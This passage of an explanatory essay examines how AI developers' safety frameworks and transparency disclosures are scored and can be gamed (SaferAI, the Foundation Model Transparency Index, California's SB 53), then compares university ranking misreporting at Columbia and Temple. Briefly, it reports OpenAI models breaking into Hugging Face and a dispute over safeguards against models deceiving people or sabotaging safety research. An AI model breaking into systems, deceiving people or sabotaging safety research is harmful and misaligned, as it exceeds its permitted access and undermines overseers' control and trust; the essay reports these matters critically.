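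Wording can also lower a score. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google named three internal councils that could review its safety decisions. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered Google's score to 10% on the criterion of having a committee that advises management, though it acknowledges in its explanation that the company has "a large number of councils" advising management on AI risk. SaferAI had no evidence that Google had abolished any of its councils, so Google lost the points for how it described them.

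SaferAI sets out to measure what companies have committed to in writing, so these changes are not necessarily gaming. Readers are misled only if they take the score as a rating of how safely the company behaves, as Semafor's headline encouraged them to do.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median score. SaferAI takes it as evidence that better frameworks are feasible now. For example, a company will struggle to argue that committing to annual external audits is impractical if a competitor has already done so.

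The ceiling is also the score that a developer could get by copying. SaferAI publishes the passages that earned each score, so a policy team could assemble a 54% framework from its competitors' best clauses. Google would not have to copy all of them. The ceiling for governance is 75% and Google has 12%, so matching the best governance clauses would add

(75 - 12) × 0.25 = 15.75 percentage points

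and take Google from 20% to about 36%, ahead of Anthropic. Google could not honestly copy every clause without some reorganisation, because some of them describe committees and officers that it would have to appoint. But it could copy many of the promises about future conduct without changing anything.

A written promise is weak evidence that a practice is feasible, because the company may never have tried to keep it. SaferAI treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as leading the field, but a company outside this group has the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean internet company with 10% overall, ties with OpenAI for the highest score on board oversight. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are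 far from a danger threshold does not yet have to act on its promises about what it will do on reaching one.

The ceiling on what a developer can score by copying others varies between dimensions. It is only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, where no company has written anything very good. SaferAI suggests that other industries already have good models for governance, such as audit departments and risk committees, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. To raise its score much in risk analysis, a developer would have to work out methods for itself, which is harder to fake.

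### Unkept promises and SaferAI's work with G42

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores whether a framework contains a commitment and cannot tell whether the commitment is any good. A company can get credit for defining the level of capability at which it will add safeguards, even if it sets that level too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also get credit for promising an audit and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence.

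The ratings also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. NVIDIA's 75% for responding to incidents, the highest score on that criterion, is based on a commitment to hold regular safety drills. Birch, the invented company that promised drills and never held one, would get credit for the same commitment. NVIDIA may well hold its drills, but its score would be the same if it didn't.

xAI did break a promise. It released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its tests. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had set in a draft of the framework, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them. Yet xAI got 75% for reporting publicly on its risks, tied for the highest score on that criterion. SaferAI did mark xAI down elsewhere, with 25% for its commitments to share test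 results, but those scores still concern what xAI wrote and not whether it published the results.

Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They argue that low scores are still informative, because a company with good practices should be willing to document them, and a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This argument is more convincing for low scores than for high ones, because it gives readers a reason to worry about Cohere's framework but no assurance that Anthropic follows its own.

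G42's third place raises a different problem, because SaferAI helped write its framework, as SaferAI discloses several times in the paper. G42 scored particularly well on details that match SaferAI's criteria, including 90% for having a management risk committee, where nine of the other companies got zero. This could happen without any favouritism, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally write what SaferAI's criteria reward. Still, G42 scored only 24% overall, so either the advice covered only part of the framework or G42 declined some of it. G42 also ranked third of twelve, ahead of Google and Meta, without being one of the leading developers.

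### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also puts Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues say the ratings differ because SaferAI considers only the commitments in a framework, whereas other raters give credit for safety research and model cards.

Meta's framework is more explicit than Google's on several points that SaferAI rewards. Meta describes how it works with experts to imagine ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and it scored 41% for this kind of analysis, against Google's 13%. It scored 63% for monitoring released models for new kinds of risk, against Google's 10%. Google wrote that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI marks down this kind of wording. Google does better on security and on regularly testing its models, so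 the totals are close enough that the rewritten audit clause alone would reverse their order.

Scope probably does not explain the whole disagreement. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also preferred Google in the domain that covers only safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Google's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. By July 2026, the gap had narrowed, with Google at a C and Meta at a C-. Reviewers grade the domain as a whole, so one might think Google's approach is better even if its wording is looser. SaferAI adds up points across 65 criteria and does not score an overall impression.

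Both rankings are reasonable, since a business customer might prefer Meta's framework if it wants a promise to point to later, or Google if it wants a supplier with a strong record of safety research. But each company can truthfully cite the rater that ranks it above the other, which is SaferAI for Meta and the AI Safety Index for Google.

### The retreat from pause commitments

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

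Some of these commitments became weaker in 2025. OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it judge its safeguards partly by what its competitors do. In September, Google allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. xAI's August revision changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed the standard it had to meet for preventing insiders from stealing the model.

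These changes barely affected the totals. Google scored 20% both in SaferAI's July 2025 edition and after the September revision, which weakened several clauses but also covered some new risks. xAI fell from 18% to 16%.

Clauses tied to competitors are a particular problem because one developer's actions can release the others from their promises. If three developers each promise a safeguard unless a competitor releases an equally capable model without it, one such release lets the other two drop the safeguard without breaking their word. Anthropic had such a clause even before its 2026 revision. If a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic wrote, its own contribution to the danger "would be small", and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum,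 an industry body, argues for flexibility on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others carry on with weaker safeguards. This concern is reasonable, since a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But the public can learn little about what a company will do from a promise that depends on its competitors' conduct.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he conceded that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. He also believed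 that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy was designed around flexibility.

Both writers agree that the new policy is less binding than people had believed the old one was. This is awkward for SaferAI, which had given credit for the old wording. Its paper scored version 2.2, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI tied for the best score on pause commitments, with 50% each. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four developers for retreating from such pledges: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to Axios, the panel called the changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

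A company loses surprisingly few points for abandoning a pause commitment. The criterion counts for a fifth of the section on applying risk limits, which is 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or 3.25% of the overall score

No company scored above 50% for this commitment, so deleting it would lower a company's score by at most 1.6 points. Google's new audit clause could raise its score by more than that. Without the commitment, Anthropic would fall from 34% to a little over 32%, probably just behind OpenAI, if the rest of its score stayed the same. The rest might rise, though, because version 3.0 of its framework added a published safety roadmap, risk reports and a section on external review.

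Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, even though the company had dropped the most prominent promise in its policy. Reviewers had criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening their pause commitments, but only Google's grade fell, to a C. OpenAI stayed at a C+ and Meta rose to a C-. Anthropic's improvement may be small, since letter grades don't show the exact averages, and reviewers may have thought that the additions to its policy outweighed the loss.

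SaferAI credited Anthropic for explaining its change publicly, unlike xAI and Google, which revised their frameworks without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues recommend that every developer publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or is merely backing out of a promise. A log also helps readers see which version of a framework a rating describes. Anthropic released four more versions of its framework between April and July 2026, the last on July 8, after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

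### How California's law discourages firm promises

SaferAI rewards firm commitments, but making them can increase a company's legal risk under California's SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about whether they comply. They are largely free to choose what the framework contains, but the state can fine them for breaking it.

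Suppose Google is deciding whether to promise an annual external audit. If it writes "may", it gets almost no credit from SaferAI but cannot break the promise. If it writes "will", it gains about two points but risks a fine under SB 53 in any year when it skips the audit. That risk gives a company that wants only the points a reason to avoid "will", but it matters little to one that fully intends to hold the audit. It also makes a firm promise more believable, because breaking it could lead to a fine. SB 53 could therefore make firm wording rarer and the remaining firm commitments more trustworthy.

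But even an honest company might prefer the word "may", because its lawyers cannot be sure that engineers will meet every deadline. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that accepting this exposure is part of being accountable. A developer might disagree. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would also bring bad publicity.

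A company could try to satisfy both regulators and raters by publishing two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. If regulators enforced only the compliance document, a developer could earn points for more ambitious promises in the other document at little legal risk. There is no evidence that Anthropic intended this, and it is unclear which document a court would hold a company to.

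SB 53 gives companies a clear incentive to write vaguely, but there is little evidence that it has already caused them to do so. xAI and Google softened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before the law took effect, and competition is enough to explain why a company would want more freedom.

An early dispute under the law shows how ambiguous wording can protect a company. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said this was the first model it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

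OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but also that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

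Whoever was right, OpenAI could make this argument only because the wording of its framework allowed it. SaferAI had given OpenAI 50%, the highest score of any company, for specifying what safeguards against misbehaving models should achieve, but noted that the requirements were vague. A company can describe its safeguards in some detail and still leave unclear when it must use them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project also complains that companies write the standards by which others judge them.

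Another dispute, in July 2026, concerned OpenAI's promise to halt development at "Critical", the top danger level in its framework. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that classification, and whether it planned to put the required safeguards in place before continuing. The answer matters because OpenAI classifies its own models, and its promise to halt applies only once a model counts as Critical. The following month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, said that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its competitors.

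## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike SaferAI, which scores developers' promises, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores their disclosures. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies can build many products. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities assess each developer's flagship model using 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what the developer has made public. A developer earns one point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough.

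About a third of the indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into the model. The rest cover the model itself and how people use it. Some indicators concern safety, such as whether the developer tested the model's risks before releasing it, but many do not, such as how much water the developer used in training.

### Why fuller disclosure is not gaming here

The transparency index measures what developers disclose, so the documents that could raise xAI's grade on the AI Safety Index without making Grok any safer would rightly earn points on it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) illustrates the difference between disclosure and conduct with the wages of people whom developers pay to write and label training data. A developer that discloses paying them one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without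 disclosing it does not. Both scores are correct, but they don't measure how well either company treats its workers.

To game this index, a developer would have to earn points for disclosures that tell the public nothing useful. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) admit in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that this was possible in earlier editions, when a developer could get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Empty answers did not always earn points, though. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked who had created the training data, and they gave the Israeli developer AI21 Labs no point for replying that most people on the internet are wealthy, younger and male.

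Some disclosures are honest but not very informative. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got all five points for usage data in 2025, although no company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Writer had said it lacks key information about how its customers use its models, and the team now gives a point to a developer that says it lacks the information and names who has it. The public learns something from this answer, but a reader who sees 100% for usage data would expect to learn how people use Writer's model.

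Yes-or-no questions make the scoring fairly consistent. In 2025, two researchers independently scored every developer on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. But a developer earns no extra points for disclosing more than the minimum. Alibaba published worked examples of how its models connect to other software, while some competitors only listed the standards they support, and each received one point.

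### From 37 to 58

| Edition | Developers scored | Who gathered the evidence | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The research team | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the developers, and the team for the other six | 41 | 95 | 14 |

For the first edition, the team searched for public information itself. The second edition kept the same 100 indicators, but the team asked developers to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. It contacted 19 developers, and 14 agreed. These 14 disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores.

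Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so new information accounts for most of the rise from 37. The other seven points could have several causes. The team also scored different companies and newer models, and the developers' reports may have cited public documents that the team missed in 2023.

The team scored AI21 Labs on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions, and the company's score rose from 25 to 75. Between the editions, AI21 published its first detailed documentation of the model and disclosed information such as the carbon emissions from training it. About half of its points in 2024 came from new information. This is a success for an index of disclosure, but a safety scorecard with the same indicators would have made AI21 appear to become three times as safe in seven months.

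The team also scored OpenAI twice on the same model, and it gained only one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was not accurate enough, which implied that OpenAI could not detect text written by GPT-4.

A score can also rise because more companies have nothing to disclose. The average for indicators on data workers went from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies reported that they did not use outside data workers. Excluding those companies, the average was 36%. Of the companies that did use outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them.

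### From 58 to 41

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, and the team announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The announcement mentions that the criteria had changed, but most of the fall came from scoring different companies. The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, while the five that dropped out had averaged about 63. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

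Even those six points reflect both harder questions and developers actually disclosing less. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. Many of the new versions are stricter. To get the point for capabilities, a developer now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To get a point for letting outsiders reproduce its tests, it has to publish the code and the prompts.

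The average score for capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, although 12 of the 13 companies still published capability tests. Only AI21 and IBM also released the code and prompts, and none disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, an indicator new to the index. Other changes to the index made points easier to get, such as requiring developers to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

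Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 said that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In 2025, it stopped disclosing both this figure and the energy used in training. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta had said that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips. Meta also released Llama 4 without a technical report, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31.

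Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to classify. The team scored it in 2024 on a model with publicly downloadable weights, and in 2025 on one whose weights Mistral has not released. Mistral also stopped submitting its own report. It lost all 15 of its points for data, labour and computing power. The company became less open about its flagship model, but some of the lost points may reflect information the team could not find without Mistral's help.

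No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores still cover models such as Claude 4 and Grok 3. Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise in 2026 because of a new EU requirement that companies publish a summary of their training data. They had matched some of their indicators to the EU's template for the summary, so a company that fills it in should earn several points.

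### What a company gains by writing its own report

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the index's team wrote averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can disclose things that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart of the people who built the model. On 59% of the indicators about data, labour and computing power, only companies that wrote their own reports got any points.

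Companies that agree to write a report may already be more open than those that don't. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. The team could find this information without the company's help, so a report should make no difference to the score. Companies that had written reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for the others.

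The companies that wrote reports were therefore already more open, which explains part of the gap. It probably does not explain all of it, because the companies that did not write reports scored 76% as high as the others on these six indicators but only 46% as high overall. There are too few companies and indicators to determine exactly how much of the gap comes from the reports.

IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 (66) also account for much of the difference in scores between companies that wrote their own reports and those that did not. The other four that wrote reports (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) averaged only 36.5. Anthropic scored 46, higher than any of those four, although the Index team prepared its report. Anthropic did, however, respond to the team's draft in detail.

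Companies can also raise their scores by responding to their initial results. The team sent every company its initial scores, and companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average. Final scores averaged 9.7 points higher than initial ones, and AI21 gained 19 points. A few changes came from the team applying its standards more evenly, but most followed from companies' responses. Some of the added points corrected the team's oversights, so a company that doesn't respond can end up with a score that is too low.

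Despite these rewards, fewer companies now take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Microsoft and Nvidia also declined and got no score, but Stanford CRFM scored xAI and Midjourney without their help and gave them 14 points each. A company that declines therefore cannot be sure of staying out of the ranking.

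### Large developers in the middle and IBM at the top

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Anthropic scored 46 points, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

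On one account, a large developer will do enough work to avoid embarrassment and then stop. Meta's record fits the second half, since the company had the highest score in 2023 and then let it collapse. The first half is less certain, because xAI is also a prominent developer and it tied for last place after declining to write a report.

The five companies might also have similar scores because their circumstances are similar, whether or not they care about the index. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over training data, which gives them a reason to say little about it. Companies that spend heavily on computing power may want to hide how they use it from competitors. The five also have enough staff to write detailed policies for users. These circumstances would explain why they did worse than other companies on how they built their models and slightly better on what happens after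 release.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. It got points on six indicators where no other company did, and it lets outside parties such as auditors access its training data. It also said that its Granite model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run. Only Writer gave a comparable figure. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find it very hard to estimate this cost, so they would also struggle to catch a company that misreported it.

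IBM probably has more to gain from disclosure than OpenAI does, and less to lose. It sells to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model, and it advertises Granite as a model they can trust. In 2024, some developers told the index's team they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency. Granite is also cheap by industry standards, since the most capable models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023. A competitor would learn less of value from IBM's methods than from those behind a leading model.

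In 2025, the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and IBM followed its format in almost every answer. This effort was aimed at the rater, but it is not gaming if the answers contain real information, as the cost figures do. Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, has partnerships with both IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that it did not affect the scores. Google's score of 41 shows no sign of favouritism towards partners.

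### EleutherAI's critique

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, objected to the whole approach in 2023. It argued that the index gave too much weight to "things that are easy for companies to address on paper" and cited Goodhart's law. In its view, the index was mostly a "pay-to-win game", because a large company could hire people to write a document for every indicator, while a small research group could not afford to, however open it was about its work.

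EleutherAI's best example was GPT-4. OpenAI had refused to disclose the model's size, training data, training method or hardware, yet it still received 48 points. EleutherAI thought researchers would have given it zero. Releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims, was worth only three points out of 100.

EleutherAI also objected to giving transparency points for writing about possible harms. It compared this to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The pamphlets may be a good idea, but customers learn nothing about the company from them. The comparison is less convincing when a developer publishes tests of its own model, since those results reveal something outsiders may not know.

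The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored it from 53 to 85. Some of the difference came from disagreement over which questions should apply to a free research model that nobody runs as a commercial service. But EleutherAI also found factual errors. For example, the index team had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the answer was in a paper linked from the model's documentation.

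Later evidence suggests that such oversights were common. In 2025, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for the six companies that had not written reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight.

Bommasani and colleagues anticipated much of the critique in their 2023 paper. They warned that developers might game the index by adding minor details on easy indicators, or by explaining why they would not share something. They admitted that they set a low bar and usually rounded half-points up. They also warned of transparency-washing, in which a company uses disclosure to look responsible and fend off stricter regulation, and they advised readers to consider the index alongside other measures. EleutherAI complained that they published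 a ranking despite having listed these dangers.

EleutherAI's criticism has some merit, because someone who sees only the ranking will miss a warning deep inside a long paper. But it wanted researchers to work with developers on specific tools and policies instead of tracking scores, which might have produced less information. Companies made 233 new disclosures for the 2024 edition alone, and some of these, such as the energy Writer used in training, would be hard to learn any other way.

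The index has also led companies to publish information that matters for safety. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. These descriptions don't prove that the protections work, but they are some evidence against EleutherAI's prediction that documents written for the index would be of almost no value to anyone.

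The 2025 revision addressed some of EleutherAI's objections. OpenAI, which had received half the points for basic facts about GPT-4, got none for information about its newer model, o3. Google explained at length why it would not reveal how much computing power it had used to train Gemini 2.5, but the explanation earned it no point for that indicator.

Companies still get many of their points for documents that are easy to write. The average score was 69% for acceptable use policies, but 26% for computing power and 15% for the properties of the training data. xAI got ten of its 14 points for how it released and documented Grok 3 and for its published rules for users and for the model's behaviour. Releasing a model's weights still earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies had done.

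## University rankings

AI scorecards are too new for anyone to know how developers would behave after decades of being graded, but universities have already been ranked for that long. U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges since the 1980s. Colleges supply much of the data for its rankings, and developers likewise supply much of the evidence for the AI Safety Index. World university rankings rely more on publication and citation counts compiled by other organisations, but universities have found ways to influence those numbers too.

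### What a higher rank is worth

Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that moving up one place in the U.S. News college rankings brought a college about 1% more applications when the magazine printed exact ranks. Rank had no effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, even if readers could see the data behind the rankings. Applicants apparently reacted more to the printed rank than to the data it summarised.

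Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* describes the U.S. News ranking as "an almost obsessive concern" at law schools. The paper treats rank as a signal of quality and finds that it affected the decisions of both applicants and schools.

Small changes in enrolment can be worth a lot of money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that Temple University's Fox School of Business charged roughly $60,000 a student for its online MBA. At that price, 300 students would bring in about $18 million, and ten more would add $600,000.

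In Good Authority's *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder say that a number of deans have lost their jobs after disappointing rankings. Many deans who dislike the rankings still try to raise their schools' positions because students, employers and trustees take them seriously.

### Columbia's rise to second place

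Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking in 18th place in 1988 and had reached second by the 2022 edition. No other leading university had climbed as far. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) compared the figures Columbia had given U.S. News with other records. Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, had no special access to its data. Every discrepancy he found favoured the university.

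| Measure | Share of the ranking formula | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8% for all class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Part of the same 8% | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with a doctorate or other terminal degree | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
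| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | About 8 to 11 |

Thaddeus estimated class sizes from Columbia's online directory, which gives the enrolment of each class. The directory does not show which graduate-level classes include undergraduates, so he calculated the percentages twice, first counting none of the graduate-level classes and then nearly all of them. Both times, the share of small classes was far below 82.5%, the highest figure any of the top 100 universities had reported.

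The gap in full-time faculty was easier to find because Columbia had given different numbers to the federal government, which publishes them. Columbia told U.S. News that it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty outside medicine. It told the government that it had 1,583 and 1,662. By convention, a part-time teacher counts as a third of a full-time one:

1,601 / (1,601 + 173/3) = 96.5%

1,583 / (1,583 + 1,662/3) = 74.1%

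U.S. News leaves out a few groups that the government counts, but Thaddeus thought these were too small to explain the difference. The two figures agreed fairly well for most universities, and Columbia's gap was by far the largest in the top 100. U.S. News could have found the gap by comparing its own data with a public database.

Columbia also did not publish the data outsiders needed to check its class sizes. All but eight of the top 100 universities published a Common Data Set, a standard form that shows the counts behind many of their percentages. Columbia prepared the form for internal use but did not release it. Chicago and Rochester, which had the next-highest shares of small classes, did not publish theirs either. Their figures may have been correct, but outsiders could not easily check them.

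Universities that did publish the form had to disclose that some of their faculty lacked terminal degrees, which lowered their scores. Columbia claimed that 100% of its faculty had them, although its own college bulletin listed 66 full-time faculty members with no more than a master's degree. One of the 66 had won a Nobel Prize, so the measure was also a poor guide to faculty quality.

Like Columbia, other universities reported flattering student-faculty ratios. The guidelines require universities to count graduate students who share their teachers with undergraduates, but all of the top ten universities appeared to leave them out. Johns Hopkins's ratio improved from 10:1 to 7:1 in a single year, almost certainly because the university changed whom it counted. Many less prestigious universities continued to follow the rules and looked worse as a result.

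### Accurate figures that still mislead

Columbia also benefited from figures that were correct. It reported that 96% of its undergraduates finished within six years, but the official definition excludes transfer students, who made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in autumn 2020. Only 85% of transfer students finished in that time. Including them would have lowered the overall rate to 92% and moved Columbia from 6th place to 26th on that measure. Graduation rates made up 22.6% of the ranking, nearly three times as much as class size.

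Thaddeus found no misreporting here, but he was concerned that the definition gives a university little reason to help transfer students graduate. At Columbia, transfer students were more likely to come from poor families and tended to get less financial aid.

Columbia's spending figures are harder to judge. It told the government it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for the same year listed $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration and $1.2 billion for patient care, which the government report did not list. Total spending was the same in both documents, so Columbia had apparently counted much of the cost of patient care as instruction.

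The label mattered because U.S. News counted instruction spending in full but multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, which was about a third at Columbia. A dollar labelled as instruction therefore counted about three times as much as a dollar labelled as research. The two reports' different accounting rules may explain some of the difference, but New York University, which also spends billions on patient care, did not appear to include that spending in instruction.

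### Columbia's admission and settlement

U.S. News first asked Columbia to substantiate its data in March 2022, after Thaddeus raised questions about it, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Columbia University Gets Booted From U.S. News Rankings* (2022). In June, Provost Mary Boyce announced that Columbia would not submit data that year while it reviewed its methods (*Provost Mary Boyce’s Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report’s Undergraduate Survey*, 2022). U.S. News then removed Columbia from its then-current ranking.

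In September, Columbia University conceded in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had relied on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and terminal degrees. The corrected figures showed that 57% of classes had under 20 students and 95.3% of full-time faculty had terminal degrees. The class-size figure was lower than Thaddeus's lowest estimate, though it covered a later semester. Columbia did not concede his other points.

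In the next ranking, published that month, Columbia fell back to 18th place. Accurate figures may not explain the whole fall, since Columbia had submitted no data for that edition. U.S. News ranks colleges even if they don't submit data. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia's US News Ranking Plummets From 2 to 18* (2022) gives the example of Reed College, which had refused to do so for nearly 30 years and still received a rank.

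Columbia stopped taking part in 2023. Two years later, it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students who said they had overpaid for their education because of the false data. The agreement covers about 22,000 people, who would get about $273 each if all applied, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025). Columbia did not have to admit wrongdoing. The deal required a judge's approval, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). The payment is about 0.2% of what the university spent in 2019–20, so the damage to its reputation was probably the larger penalty.

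### False reporting at Temple

Columbia said its errors came from faulty methods, but a jury found fraud at Temple University's Fox School of Business. U.S. News ranked the school's online MBA first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018, based partly on false information about its students.

One of the false figures was the number of students who had taken the GMAT, a business school entrance test. U.S. News penalised online programmes if fewer than three-quarters of new students had submitted a score from the GMAT or a similar test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fox reported that all of its new online students had submitted GMAT scores, when far fewer had.

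Temple hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate. Temple University's *Findings and Recommendations from Jones Day Investigation into Rankings Information* describes several other ways Fox improved its figures. An employee rounded students' undergraduate grade averages up to the next tenth, so that 3.22 became 3.30. The school reported average debt among all graduates, including those who had borrowed nothing, although U.S. News had asked only about those with debt. Jones Day could not establish whether the school misreported this figure deliberately or by mistake. The school also made classes look smaller by dividing the number of students by the combined number of instructors and "academic coaches".

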